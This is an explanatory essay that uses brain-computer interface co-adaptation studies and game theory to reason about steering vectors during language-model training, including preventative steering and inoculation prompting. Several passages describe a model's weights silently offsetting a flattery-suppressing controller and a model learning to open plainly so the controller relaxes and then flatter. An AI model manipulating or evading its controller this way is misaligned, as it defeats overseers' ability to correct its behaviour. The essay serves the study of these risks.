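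The one-dimensional model gives some support to the noise explanation. If the penalty is very small and the user fully corrects the error seen in each interval, each update in the model reverses the error's sign and shrinks it to 75% of its previous size with the fast decoder and 25% with the slow one. Even with the fast decoder, the error falls to about a tenth of its original size after eight updates, or about two and a half minutes. In the experiment, the gap between the two decoders lasted for the full five minutes. That is easier to explain if noise keeps disturbing the user and decoder, though real users may also learn in ways that the model leaves out.

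In pilot tests Madduri also tried α = 0.5, and only the fastest setting, α = 0.25, hurt control. The two slower settings did not differ significantly, so the result does not show that slower is always better. This fits the broad range of workable rates that Müller and colleagues found. People also struggled with a rapidly adapting interface in an earlier experiment with body movements that Madduri and colleagues review. Yet several of the best-performing decoders for brain implants adapt fast. Madduri suggests that the experienced users of those implants may learn at a different speed from beginners.

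The company's controller also updates itself from a limited sample of answers. This suggests that a controller that relies mostly on the latest batch would do worse than one that averages over several batches. The company could test which of the two explanations is right by keeping the fast setting and scoring four times as many answers at each check. Most of the harm should disappear if noise caused it, but would persist if the two learners were overshooting.

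The encoder result also suggests that a model's weights would adapt less to a push that keeps changing. But gradient descent would still adapt to the average push, so making the controller erratic would do little to stop the model from compensating.

### Effort and starting points

Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 weakened the decoder, as intended, and strengthened the users' encoders (p < 0.05), meaning that their muscles responded more to the same target movement or tracking error. In Gillam's article, Sam Burden, one of the study's senior researchers, suggests a possible use in rehabilitation, where an interface could draw out muscle activity that is hard to ask for in words.

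The extra effort only partly compensated for the weaker decoder, so the cursor moved more slowly under the high penalty. Some people worked harder and kept the speed, some kept their effort the same and accepted a slower cursor, and others did some of both. Madduri identified these groups by eye among only 14 people, so the boundaries between them are rough.

The penalty had no significant effect on how much tracking improved (p = 0.33). This is limited support for the theory, because in the one-dimensional model a decoder penalty ten times as large makes the final task error ten times as large, and Madduri chose the two penalties after pilot tests so that they would not affect task error. Perhaps both penalties were so small that the predicted shortfall was too small to detect among ordinary tracking mistakes. The shift in effort is a better test of the model, and it went in the predicted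 direction.

The result suggests that limiting a steering controller's strength would shift part of its work into the model's weights, provided that training and the controller push the model toward the same behavior. If customers liked plain answers, a tighter limit on ε should make the model plainer with steering off, while the steered score changes little. The slower cursor suggests that something outside the score, such as the length of the answers, may change instead. The prediction does not apply if customers reward flattery, because training would not teach the model to avoid it, and a weaker vector would leave more flattery in the answers.

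The decoder's starting point had no detectable effect on performance (p = 0.67). The one-dimensional model has two mirror-image solutions, so a decoder that starts with negative weights should lead people to reverse the relation between muscle activity and movement, but people did not do this. Madduri thinks they probably already had habits for moving a cursor.

A small trace of the starting point did remain. Madduri paired the average encoder people reached from one starting point with the average decoder from the other. These mismatched pairs differed significantly from matched pairs on some measures of fit but not on others. So the starting point may have biased what people learned without affecting how well they did the task.

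Two training runs with slightly different steering vectors might likewise end with the same flattery score but different weights. The company could test this by swapping the vectors between the two finished models. If the human result also holds for models, each model would do slightly worse with the other's vector, a difference that would not show up in the scores from the original runs.

### Stable skill with a fixed decoder

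Madduri's decoders started over every five minutes, so people had little time to become skilled with any one of them. In *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, Ganguly and Carmena (2009) kept a single decoder fixed for up to 19 days.

Two macaques had electrodes in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. The monkeys first used an arm to move a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets. The researchers fitted a linear decoder to the neural activity during these movements. They then restrained the arm and let the decoder move the cursor from neural activity alone. To make sure any change came from learning, they used only neurons they could recognise from one day to the next, 15 in one monkey and 10 in the other.

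At first the cursor wandered, but with daily practice the monkeys became faster and more accurate, and eventually they performed well from the first minutes of each session. In the longest series, performance levelled off after day 8. From then until day 19, the preferred direction (the direction of movement for which a neuron fires most) did not change significantly in 14 of the 15 neurons. Ganguly and Carmena call this stable pattern a cortical map. Accuracy depended on the whole group of neurons, since removing three cut it by more than half.

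The map was specific to the decoder. Neurons in a group are often correlated, so two decoders can predict arm movements equally well while giving different weights to individual neurons. When the researchers replaced the practised decoder with one fitted on another day, performance dropped, but it recovered quickly once they restored the practised decoder. When they refitted the decoder every day, performance varied more and no stable map formed during the experiment.

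The decoder's consistency seems to have mattered more than how natural its design was. In another test, the researchers shuffled the decoder's weights among 41 neurons, so it could no longer predict arm movements. The monkey still learned to use it within days and got 94% of trials right on days 3 to 8.

A monkey could also learn a new decoder while keeping its skill with an old one. It practised with both every day, and by the fourth day it succeeded in 97.5% of trials with one and 99% with the other. Nine of the 15 neurons had significantly different tuning under the two decoders, while the map for the old decoder stayed stable.

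In a commentary on *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, Lebedev (2017) finds the evidence of learning very convincing but the account of what the neurons did less convincing. When neural activity controls the cursor, a neuron's measured preferred direction depends partly on its weight in the decoder. Even a neuron that fires at random can appear to prefer a direction, because its activity pushes the cursor that way.

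Lebedev also argues that the time windows were a poor match. The decoder used ten successive 100-millisecond bins of activity, but the researchers measured tuning over 200 milliseconds or two seconds. The monkeys might also have pressed against the arm restraint in different directions. Ganguly and Carmena had recorded muscle activity but, Lebedev notes, did not present results that ruled this out. These objections do not affect the behavioural findings, which matter most for steering.

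If a language model behaves similarly, long training with one steering vector would fit the model's weights to that vector. Suppose the company extracts a second flattery vector from different prompts, and both work equally well on the original model. After weeks of training with the first, the second might do worse. This would complicate the obvious remedy for direction drift, which is to extract the vector again. The new vector may describe flattery in the current model more accurately, but suddenly replacing the old one could undo a useful fit between the weights and the controller. Alternating the two vectors during training might teach the model to work with both.

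### Adaptation that preserves a skill

Daily refitting prevented a stable map, but Orsborn and colleagues (2014), in *Closed-Loop Decoder Adaptation Shapes Neural Plasticity for Skillful Neuroprosthetic Control*, found that lasting skill can develop with an adaptive decoder. Their monkeys learned to use a decoder that adapted to make the interface usable at the start and to compensate when the recorded neural signals changed. Such changes are hard to avoid in long-term use because an implant doesn't keep recording exactly the same neurons.

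The monkeys' performance improved as the decoder adapted, and they kept the skill from day to day. The skill also became less vulnerable to interference from the brain's natural movement networks. According to Madduri and colleagues, stable neural encodings also formed in this work even though the decoder changed, and the amount of decoder adaptation influenced how much the encoders changed.

The way the decoder changed probably explains much of the contrast with Ganguly and Carmena. They refit the decoder daily using activity recorded while the monkey moved its arm, so a new decoder didn't reflect what the monkey had learned to do without the arm. Closed-loop adaptation uses activity from brain control, so it can adjust the decoder to fit the skill the monkey already has. The two studies differ in other ways, so their results can't show whether this explanation is right.

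Some evidence comes from people too. Madduri and colleagues cite work by Silversmith and colleagues (2020) with a participant who had formed a stable neural encoding for moving a cursor in two dimensions. The participant learned to produce a mouse click as well, without losing any cursor control. Decoder adaptation has also kept interfaces working consistently for months.

For a steering system, this favours small corrections over repeated fresh starts. The company could measure flattery in the current model while steering is on, and then blend the result with the old vector:

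v ← αv(old) + (1 − α)v(new)

This is SmoothBatch applied to a steering vector. It should track drift in the direction while giving the weights time to adapt, though this is an inference. The case for it is weaker if the weights change in ways that counteract the controller, because they can also offset a gradual, predictable change more easily.

### Decoders that a brain can hardly learn

Some decoders remain unusable even with practice. If the activity of two neurons always rises and falls together, an animal can easily use a decoder that moves the cursor according to their sum. But a decoder that uses their difference keeps the cursor still until the animal learns to activate one neuron without the other.

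The activity of large groups of neurons also mostly follows a small number of shared patterns, so it occupies only a small part of the conceivable combinations. Neuroscientists call this part the intrinsic manifold. Sadtler, Golub and colleagues (2014) used a brain-computer interface with monkeys to test whether the manifold limits learning. As *Perturbing low dimensional activity manifolds in spiking neuronal networks* summarises the result, the monkeys learned quickly when the decoder's mapping stayed within the manifold, but much more slowly or not at all when it lay outside.

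The monkey still has a lot to learn when the new mapping stays within the manifold. With ten shared patterns, an experimenter can reassign their roles in 3,628,800 ways (10 factorial), and most of these would send the cursor in the wrong direction at first. The monkey can adjust by producing a familiar pattern for a different target. A mapping outside the manifold requires combinations of activity that the monkey does not normally produce. *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties of the cortical neural circuits for voluntary motor control in non-human primates* concludes that the manifold may determine which motor skills are easy or difficult to learn.

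The origin of the manifold is less clear. It could reflect the wiring between neurons. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* mentions that laboratory tasks may instead be so simple that only a few patterns of neural activity appear. In that case, some decoders might look unlearnable only because the animal has had no reason to produce the patterns they need.

The monkey's mastery of a shuffled decoder can be reconciled with the findings of Sadtler and colleagues, because the monkey had days to practise and even a shuffled set of weights probably responds to some patterns that the neurons can already produce. Lebedev reads the manifold result as a constraint on the maps that Ganguly and Carmena found. Gradual training can also extend the limit on what users can learn. Madduri and colleagues cite evidence that changing a decoder in small steps helped users control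 interfaces that had been hard to learn at first.

However, in a study of 168 beginners who used an interface controlled by electroencephalography (electrical signals recorded from the scalp), 22% never achieved efficient control, even with an adaptive decoder. Madduri and colleagues suggest that these people may have been unable to change the signals the decoder relied on.

Simulations suggest that an adaptive decoder also needs an up-to-date estimate of the manifold. In *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits*, a simulated decoder performed worse when this estimate was frozen, even though its other weights could adapt. The paper proposes the same test for real brain-computer interfaces. The equivalent mistake in steering would be to keep adjusting ε while v describes an old version of the model.

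The limit on learning may not carry over well to steered models. A steering vector computed as a difference of means already lies along a direction in which the model's activations vary. By analogy with the monkeys, the weights should adapt quickly to a push in that direction, whether by accommodation, compensation or absorption. They should adapt more slowly to a push of the same size in a direction where the activations hardly vary.

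But gradient descent can change a network more directly than practice changes a brain. For example, if the steered layer has a constant term, training can adjust that term to cancel a constant push in any direction, whether or not the push lies within the manifold. A limit would be more likely to appear in the later layers, which have had little training on unusual activations and may respond to them poorly or not at all. A developer could train two copies of a model, one with each kind of push, and compare how many steps each needs to bring its training loss back down.

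### Freezing the decoder

Engineers often let a decoder adapt at first and then hold it fixed. One reason is that supervised adaptation requires knowing what the user was trying to do, which is possible in a training game but not in everyday use. Many also believe that people learn better with a fixed decoder. One argument is that the task keeps changing if the decoder does, and another is that a decoder that does too much of the work makes users lazy.

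Cunha, Perdikis and colleagues (2021), in *Post-Adaptation Effects in a Motor Imagery Brain-Computer Interface Online Coadaptive Paradigm*, tested what happens at the moment a brain-computer interface changes. They recruited 20 people who had never used such an interface. Participants played a game in which they struck a cartoon ghost by imagining squeezing a lemon. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity, and a classifier distinguished the imagined movement from rest.

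After ten trials of calibration, the computer retrained the classifier every ten trials, using at most the latest 80. This continued for three runs of 80 trials, about 30 minutes. The researchers then froze the classifier for two more runs, about 20 minutes.

Freezing made no detectable difference to mean accuracy, which was about 61% in both phases (p = 0.455). Participants felt equally satisfied and about equally in control, and their brain activity during imagined movement was no less stable after the freeze. One of four measures of how clearly the brain signals separated imagery from rest rose slightly (p = 0.025), but the increase was no longer significant when the researchers removed any two of four unusual participants.

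The earlier adaptation had still helped. In a simulation on the recorded data, the first classifier, fitted to only ten trials, did significantly worse than the adapted one in both phases. Accuracy stayed flat after the first run or two, so Cunha and colleagues think the classifier quickly adapted to abilities the participants already had. They found no strong evidence that the participants themselves learned much.

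This makes the experiment a weak test of whether freezing the classifier reduces accuracy. If the users were hardly changing, a fixed classifier would have lost little accuracy. Accuracy was also close to the 58% that a participant needed to beat chance, which left little room for a visible drop. Everyone had the adaptive phase first, and no comparison group continued with adaptation, so any benefit of practice could have hidden a small drop caused by freezing. Cunha and colleagues point out that brain signals tend to change more between sessions than within one.

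Freezing a steering controller means holding ε and v at their latest values, not switching steering off. By inference from this study, freezing a controller that has already settled should not immediately change the steered score. But the company's model would go on training, and its weights could then offset the push while the controller was unable to respond. A useful test would therefore have to run for at least as many training steps as the model needs to offset a fixed push, alongside a second copy whose controller keeps adapting.

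## Two learners with different goals

When a person uses a forearm interface, the person and the decoder both work to bring the cursor to the target. In the company's case, however, training on customers' ratings pushes the flattery score towards 60 while the controller pushes it towards 35, so no score satisfies both. Where the score ends up depends on how fast each side adapts, how heavily each is penalized for effort, and whether either takes the other's reactions into account.

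### A tug-of-war over one number

The following example is an invented illustration, not a result from a study. Let the output be

y = w + s

where w is the contribution of the model's weights and s is the contribution of steering. Training changes w to bring y to m, and the controller changes s to bring y to c. At each step

w ← w − a(y − m)

s ← s − b(y − c)

with a and b as the two learning rates. Adding the two lines gives an update for y alone. If a + b is below 2, y settles at

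y = (am + bc) / (a + b)

which is a compromise weighted by speed. Take m = 1, c = 0 and both rates 0.1, where 1 stands for the company's score of 60 and 0 for its target of 35. Then y settles at 0.5, a score of 47.5, and anyone who watches only the score sees a stable compromise.

But neither learner has reached its goal, so they keep compensating for each other without limit. Training adds 0.05 to w at every step, and the controller subtracts 0.05 from s. If w and s both start at zero, they reach 5.25 and −4.75 after 100 steps. If the company then switched steering off, the output would jump from 0.5 to 5.25, more than five times training's target.

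A real system would reach some limit, since 5.25 corresponds to a flattery score of 166 out of 100. Very strong steering also makes text incoherent. If training continues without steering, the rebound fades, because each step closes a tenth of the gap between w and 1. If the company instead stops training and releases the model, the rebound is permanent.

When two learners share a goal and pay no penalty, w and s can also trade places without changing y, but only noise moves them. Disagreement moves them steadily in one direction. The learners are still walking down a single surface,

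φ = ½(w + s)² − mw − cs

but it has no bottom, because φ keeps falling as w rises and s drops. Madduri and colleagues describe games with a potential function as those in which the players' aims are exactly aligned. That is too narrow. It is enough that each player's setting has the same effect on the other's slope, as it does here.

### What effort penalties change

Penalties give the surface a bottom. Let the model pay a penalty p and the controller a penalty q, so that the updates become −a(y − m + pw) and −b(y − c + qs). The output then settles at

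y = (qm + pc) / (p + q + pq)

and the learning rates drop out of the formula. The table uses m = 1, c = 0 and a penalty of 0.1 wherever there is one. The column for w also gives the output right after someone switches steering off.

| Who pays a penalty | Output y | Model's part w | Steering s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | rises by 0.05 a step | falls by 0.05 a step |
| Controller only | 1 | 11 | −10 |
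| Model only | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Both | 0.48 | 5.24 | −4.76 |

When only one learner is penalized for effort, the other reaches its goal exactly. The row where only the model is penalized is the most misleading. The output matches the controller's target, as if training had accommodated the steering, but turning steering off would cause a rebound of 10. With both penalties, the rebound is finite but still large, and halving both roughly doubles it, to 10.2.

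The output y also settles long before w and s do. With both penalties at 0.1, y covers half the distance to its final value in about three steps, while w and s take about 70. During that time, the steering strength is the only visible sign of the conflict.

Most of this effort is wasted. If w and s were both 0.24, the output would still be 0.48, and each learner's cost (half the squared error plus the penalty) would be less than a tenth of what it is. But either learner could then lower its own cost by pushing harder, so they would not stay at those values. People behave similarly. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) had pairs of people play physical versions of the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game, in which players compete for control while trying to save effort. The pairs mostly ended in the uncooperative outcome, but cooperative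 solutions appeared when one person played both sides, one with each hand. The company is similar to the person playing both sides, because it chooses both the training reward and the steering target. It could end the conflict by changing the reward.

Two small transformers reached the same kind of compromise in Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle (2025), *Convergence Dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned Objectives*. They took turns revising a shared list of numbers, each moving it towards its own fixed target. The list settled at a point that matched neither target, and across 1,000 simulated interactions the error grew with the angle between the targets. The resting point is a weighted average like the one above, except that the weights come from the data in each network's prompt. Each network ends up furthest from its target in the directions where the other's data dominate.

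Cosentino and colleagues also show that one side can win outright if it completely cancels the other's push at every turn, and runs with the language model GPT-5-mini supported this. However, the task was a simple regression problem, and the winning side had to know the other's target and data. No model's weights changed either. Both sides overwrote the same numbers, so no hidden opposition could build up and later rebound.

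### Conflicts that go in circles

Some conflicts never settle at all. Suppose the model has two ways of flattering, praising the customer's taste and praising the customer's intelligence. Let w measure how much more it uses the first than the second, and let s measure how much harder the controller suppresses the first. Training moves the model away from whatever the controller suppresses, and the controller suppresses whatever the model uses:

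w ← w − as

s ← s + bw

With both rates at 0.1, the pair completes a loop about every 63 steps, and each loop is 37% wider than the last. Meanwhile, the total amount of flattery may hardly change. A penalty of 0.1 on both settings is enough to make the loops shrink.

No surface like φ exists for this game, because the two learners' settings affect each other's slopes in opposite directions. In such games, a learner can follow the slope of its own loss downward and the loss can still rise, because the other learner moves too.

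### Leaders, followers and rules

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of settings at which neither learner can lower its loss by changing only its own setting. The bottom row of the table above is an example. Without penalties, the game has no Nash equilibrium, because at any output at least one learner can lower its loss by changing its setting.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player leads by choosing a setting, knowing that the follower will then do whatever is best for itself. Suppose the controller leads in the game where both players have penalties of 0.1. The model will offset ten elevenths of any push, so strong steering incurs a large penalty and achieves little. The controller's best choice is a mild push of −0.76, to which the model responds with w = 1.60, and the output is 0.84. Compared with the Nash equilibrium, the controller's cost falls from 1.25 to 0.38 and the model's from 1.51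 to 0.14. The controller gains by leading, but only because it steers much less. The company might not call this a success, since the flattery score would be 56, although the rebound would be much smaller.

Who leads depends on timing. Madduri and colleagues describe a leader that makes one move while the follower makes several, so the faster player is the follower. Timing also matters in strategic classification, where people change their behaviour to get a better decision from an algorithm. According to *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021), either side can become the leader depending on how often each updates, and letting the people lead can reduce the risk for both sides. The evidence on which order each side prefers comes only from simple linear and logistic models.

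In a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits in advance to a rule for responding to whatever the follower does, instead of committing to a fixed setting. For example, the controller could measure the model's unsteered output and always apply s = −w. This cancels any flattery the model adds, so adding it takes effort and gains the model nothing. The model's best response is w = 0. The output is then 0 without steering, and there is no rebound.

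Each player may also form an expectation about how the other reacts. If both expectations are correct, and each player makes its best choice given its own expectation, economists call the result a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium.

### A game between people and an adapting machine

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested whether people really end up at these points. They ran three experiments online, each with a different group of 20 people. A participant moved a cursor left or right to choose a number h between −1 and 1, and the machine chose a number x, which it kept hidden. The screen showed a bar whose height reflected the participant's cost, and the only instruction was to keep the bar as small as possible. The costs were

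human's cost = ½h² + (7/30)x² − (1/3)hx + (2/15)h − (22/75)x + 12/125

machine's cost = ½x² + h² − hx

The human's cost is lowest, at zero, when h = 0.1 and x = 0.7, and the machine's cost is lowest when h and x are both zero. Their aims therefore differ but are not exactly opposed. The experimenters chose the coefficients so that each kind of equilibrium lies at a different point. Putting those points into the formulas gives the costs below.

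| Equilibrium | h | x | Human's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg, human leads | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectures | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Reverse Stackelberg, machine sets the rule | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

**A machine that adapts its action.** The machine's slope in x is x − h, so gradient descent makes it chase the participant's cursor:

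x ← (1 − α)x + αh

The experimenters tried seven values of the rate α from 0 to 1. At α = 0, the machine's action x stayed at −0.2, and the participant's best response was h = −0.2, the Nash point. At α = 1, the machine copied the participant's every move, so x always equaled h. The participant's cost was then (2/5)h² − (4/25)h + 12/125, which is lowest at h = 0.2.

Participants' typical actions lay near the Nash point when the machine was slowest and near the point where the human leads when it was fastest, although nobody had told them that the machine would follow. If the machine updated with each of the 60 samples recorded per second, it closed half the gap to the cursor in about a thirtieth of a second at α = 0.3 and in nearly four seconds at α = 0.003. A participant facing the fast machine would see the full consequences of each move almost at once and could use them, so the machine's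 predictability gave the human the leader's advantage.

**A machine that models the human.** Here the machine followed a rule x = Lh and ran trials in pairs. In one trial of each pair it added a small constant to its rule. By comparing the participant's typical actions in the two trials, it estimated K, the amount by which h changes when x changes by one. It then adopted the rule that would be best if K stayed the same:

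L ← (1 − 2K) / (1 − K)

The participants' response to the new rule changed K, and the machine estimated K again. In theory, L rises from 1 to 1.17, then to 1.26, and approaches 1.35, where both sides' expectations are correct. Over ten rounds, play moved in this direction. The shift was statistically significant in the machine's rule but not in the actions. The machine's estimates of K never differed significantly from the theoretical values.

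This information did not help the machine. By the formulas, moving from the human-led equilibrium to consistent conjectures doubles the machine's cost and lowers the human's by a quarter. The machine's updates used people's reactions to its current rule but did not account for how they would react to the next one.

**A machine that adapts its rule.** The last group faced a machine that also ran trials in pairs, but with two slightly different slopes L. It compared its own cost in the two trials and moved L in the cheaper direction. This includes the participant's reaction automatically, because the machine measures its cost after the participant has adjusted. Against a rule x = Lh the best human reply is

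h = (22L − 10) / (35L² − 50L + 75)

which is 0.2 at L = 1 and zero at L = 5/11. With that slope, the most a participant can do for themselves is to play zero, exactly what the machine's cost calls for.

After ten rounds, the machine's cost did not differ significantly from the lowest possible cost, though its final rule differed from 5/11. Participants did worse than at the human-led equilibrium where the experiment had started, even though they responded well to every rule they faced. The machine never estimated what they wanted. Results were similar in variations with a different starting slope, nine different machine goals and other kinds of cost function.

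With 20 people per group, a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence of an exact match. The pattern across groups is more convincing because the same theory predicted three different outcomes. But the tasks were very simple, with one number per player and immediate feedback on cost.

The results suggest that a controller that responds quickly by a predictable rule can give an advantage to the learner it is supposed to control. But the machine could respond to the cursor almost instantly in both the first and the last experiment, and the main difference was the slope of its rule, which was 1 in one case and close to 5/11 in the other. A well-chosen rule protects the controller, which can find one by trying alternatives and waiting for the learner to adapt to each.

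### When the learner is trained by gradient descent

People in these experiments did something that ordinary training doesn't. Chasnov and colleagues note that the first result would not have occurred if the human had been following gradient descent too, because changing the rates in simultaneous gradient play leaves the stationary points where they are. The arithmetic shows why. With x held fixed, the slope of the human's cost is

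h − x/3 + 2/15

A learner that follows this slope settles at h = −0.2 even if the machine copies every move. To reach 0.2, the learner must account for how its own change in h changes x.

*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, a follow-up experiment, came close to testing this in people. Thirty people saw only their current cost, shown as the size of a circle. Another 30 saw a map of the costs at nearby positions, calculated as if the machine would stay where it was. Gradient descent uses the same information. People with the map generally played closer to the Nash equilibrium, although a machine that adapted faster still moved them towards the Stackelberg equilibrium.

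The researchers then simulated a learner that tries a small step in each direction, lets the machine respond for ten updates, and compares the costs. The simulation reproduced the shift from Nash to Stackelberg, even in a game with 64 numbers on one side and 128 on the other. A slow machine hardly moves in ten updates, so the learner treats it as fixed, but a fast machine finishes responding within the test, and the learner takes advantage of that response.

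A language model is trained to influence its controller only if its training signal includes the controller's response. In the company's case, the signal mostly excludes it. The controller changes ε only every hundred steps, so all eight answers that GRPO compares come from the same steering strength, and the comparison does not favour answers that will make the controller relax later. If the model learned flattery that the scorer misses and the controller relaxed in response, the extra gain in ratings would be a by-product that training had not optimised for.

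Several changes to the set-up would alter this, though these are inferences and not findings about language models:

- If the controller adjusts ε within an answer, each sampled answer already reflects its reactions. A model might learn to open plainly, so that the controller eases off, and flatter afterwards. The same could happen in a long task in which the controller adjusts many times before the reward arrives.
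- In supervised fine-tuning, the programmer decides whether the gradient passes through the calculation of ε or treats ε as a constant. Only in the first case does an update allow for the controller's reaction.
- If the company trains several models and keeps the one customers like best, it selects on the final outcome. This favours a model whose controller happened to relax, even if no single training step did.

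Ordinary gradient descent also gives a learner some protection against a machine that adapts its rule. If the machine used the rule x = 5h/11, a learner that treats x as fixed would stop at h = −0.16 instead of zero. The machine's loss would be 0.016, barely below the 0.020 at the Nash equilibrium, and no other slope would reduce it noticeably further. People were easier to manipulate because they took the machine's reactions into account.

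A controller can still lead a gradient-trained model in the plainer sense, by holding a strength until the weights have adapted, measuring the result, and trying another. It does not need access to the training objective, just as the machine in the experiments had no access to the human's cost function. The same approach could work for a controller meant to help. *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play* (Isa, 2026) studies, with 80 human participants, whether a helper that observes only another agent's actions can align with that agent's hidden objective.

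In *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates*, Chasnov, Ratliff and colleagues (2019) found that unequal learning rates change the path the players take, how fast they converge, and which starting points lead to which equilibrium. Compared with equal rates from the same starting point, unequal rates tend to favour the slower player. If a game has several equilibria, a controller's speed could therefore determine which one the pair reaches, even though it cannot move any of them.

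A controller that always applies s = −w holds the output at 0, but the final value of w depends on whether training takes this rule into account. Suppose the model's penalty is 0.1. If training accounts for the rule, w goes to zero, and switching steering off leaves the output at 0. If training instead treats s as fixed, it keeps increasing w because the output stays below the target of 1, and w stops growing only when it reaches 10.

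## What a model learns when steering is on during training

In most experiments on language models, the steering vector stays fixed, so the controller does not adjust as the model's weights change. What the model learns then depends mainly on where the training targets come from.

Suppose the company fine-tunes its model on answers that its staff wrote in advance, which score 60 for flattery. The unsteered model also scores 60, and steering lowers its output by 25 points. As before, treat the scores as if they add. Let w be the score that the weights produce on their own, s the effect of steering and t the score of the training answers. With steering on, fine-tuning closes the gap between the steered output and the data,

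w ← w + a(t − w − s)

and stops when

w = t − s

which here is 60 − (−25) = 85. With a = 0.1, w reaches about 76 after ten steps and is within a point of 85 after forty. The weights have compensated. Steered answers score 60, like the data, and switching steering off gives 85.

Now suppose the company collects answers from the steered model, which score 35, and fine-tunes the unsteered model on them. The weights have to produce the whole effect without help, so w moves from 60 to

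w + s = 60 − 25 = 35

This is absorption. The answers stay plain with steering off, and turning steering back on would push the score down to 10.

| Training answers | Steering during updates | Final score, steering off | Final score, steering on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written in advance, score 60 | On | 85 | 60 |
| Sampled once from the steered model, score 35 | Off | 35 | 10 |
| Sampled once from the steered model, score 35 | On | 60 | 35 |
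| Sampled afresh from the steered model at every step | Off | falls by 2.5 a step | falls by 2.5 a step |

A model that trains on its own steered answers with steering on learns nothing about flattery, because the vector already accounts for the whole difference between steered and unsteered answers. If the company instead trains the model with steering off and keeps sampling new answers from the steered version, the target level of flattery falls as the weights change. Something else has to stop the decline, such as a penalty for departing from the original model.

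Reinforcement learning can go either way, depending on whether the developer updates the steered model or the unsteered one.

Compensation is useful when the data are worse than the model. Suppose the staff's answers score 80 for flattery. Ordinary fine-tuning would raise w from 60 to 80. If the company steers towards flattery by 20 points during training, w stays at 80 − 20 = 60. Steering by 40 points would lower w to 40.

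### Preventative steering

Anthropic built a defence on this idea. It has three steps:

1. Extract a vector v for the unwanted trait as a difference of means, from answers written under instructions that encourage the trait and under instructions that discourage it.
2. Fine-tune on the risky data while adding εv to the activations, with ε positive, so that the push is towards the trait.
3. Remove the vector and use the model without it.

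The steering vector stays fixed throughout training. Anthropic tested the method on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mainly for three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts. The team built datasets that would normally induce these traits. One contained wrong answers to maths questions, and models trained on it became more evil, more sycophantic and less truthful. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment when training on a narrow fault leads to broad bad behaviour.

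Anthropic first tried fine-tuning the model normally, then subtracting the vector whenever the finished model generated text. This reversed the personality changes but lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Adding the vector during training, called preventative steering, also suppressed the traits, with little or no loss on MMLU. This is likely because subtraction disturbs the finished model at every token it generates, while preventative steering disturbs the model only during training, when the weights can still adjust.

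By the arithmetic above, the vector protects the model only while it is applied, so further fine-tuning on the same data without it should teach the model the trait. Anthropic's comparison of the method to a vaccine could therefore mislead, because a vaccine protects against later exposure.

The strength of the steering also affects what the model learns. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on intensely evil answers and had another model grade the result for evil from 0 to 100. Without a defence, the trained model scored 92. With a fixed vector during training and none during the test, it scored 63 at strength 1, 33 at strength 2 and 3 at strength 9. But an oversized vector can make training diverge and leave the model incoherent, so a developer can't just choose the largest strength.

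### Clean data and new facts

If the weights settle at t − s, preventative steering should also affect the model when the data are harmless. The model has no bad trait to learn from such data, so compensating for the steering should leave it with less of the trait than it had before training.

In follow-up experiments, the researchers who developed the method trained Qwen2.5-7B on correct medical answers and on answers the model had written itself. Neither dataset induces the traits, but with preventative steering, the scores for sycophancy and making up facts fell from their original levels to about zero. The evil score started near zero and stayed there, but the scale ends at zero, so it can't show an overshoot. MMLU scores barely changed.

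A smaller check applied the "evil" vector at strength 3 while training on the correct medical answers. The model trained with steering scored 72.3 on MMLU, compared with 68.8 after ordinary fine-tuning and 72.4 for the original model. Medical mistakes dropped from 12% to 4% with or without steering. So the vector did not stop the model from learning medicine, although these tests would not detect subtler harm, such as needless bluntness.

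Teaching a model new facts is a harder case because, for the model, events from after its training period are much like inventions. Fine-tuning on such events might teach it the events, but might also teach it to state things it doesn't know. The researchers wrote 1,000 such facts, turned each into 20 short question-and-answer conversations, and compared the two ways of steering at strengths that brought made-up statements back to the original level.

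| | New facts answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Before training | 6% |
| Fine-tuning without steering | 93% |
| Fine-tuning, then steering against the vector | 37% |
| Steering towards the vector during fine-tuning | 79% |

Steering after training reduced the new knowledge by 56 percentage points, and preventative steering reduced it by 14. We would expect some loss if the vector also carries part of the model's tendency to state the new facts, because the vector supplies that part during training and is absent afterwards.

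### Steering vectors and inoculation prompts

A prompt can serve the same purpose as the vector without requiring access to the activations. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples and leaves it out after training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that this instruction substantially lowered emergent misalignment in three settings. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the rate of emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini fell from about 20% to about 3%.

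Grant and colleagues asked whether the two defences work the same way. They mostly used Qwen2.5-7B and the trait "evil", and trained a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of weights added to the frozen original ones. When they started from models that earlier training had made evil, the vector reduced the trait substantially, but the prompts reduced it only modestly.

To find out why, Grant and colleagues looked at the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. Following this gradient downhill gives the direction in which training would like to move each activation. Its agreement with the trait vector is

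C = cos(−∂L/∂h, v)

where L is the loss and h an activation. If C is positive, training pushes towards the trait, and if C is negative, training pushes away from it. The table shows C and the loss before training started, and where the activations lay along v afterwards, with every defence removed.

| Defence | C at the start | Loss per token | Activations along v after training, relative to the original model |
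|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0122 | 3.70 | +5.7 |
| "Evil" vector, strength 2 | −0.0214 | 3.97 | −7.0 |
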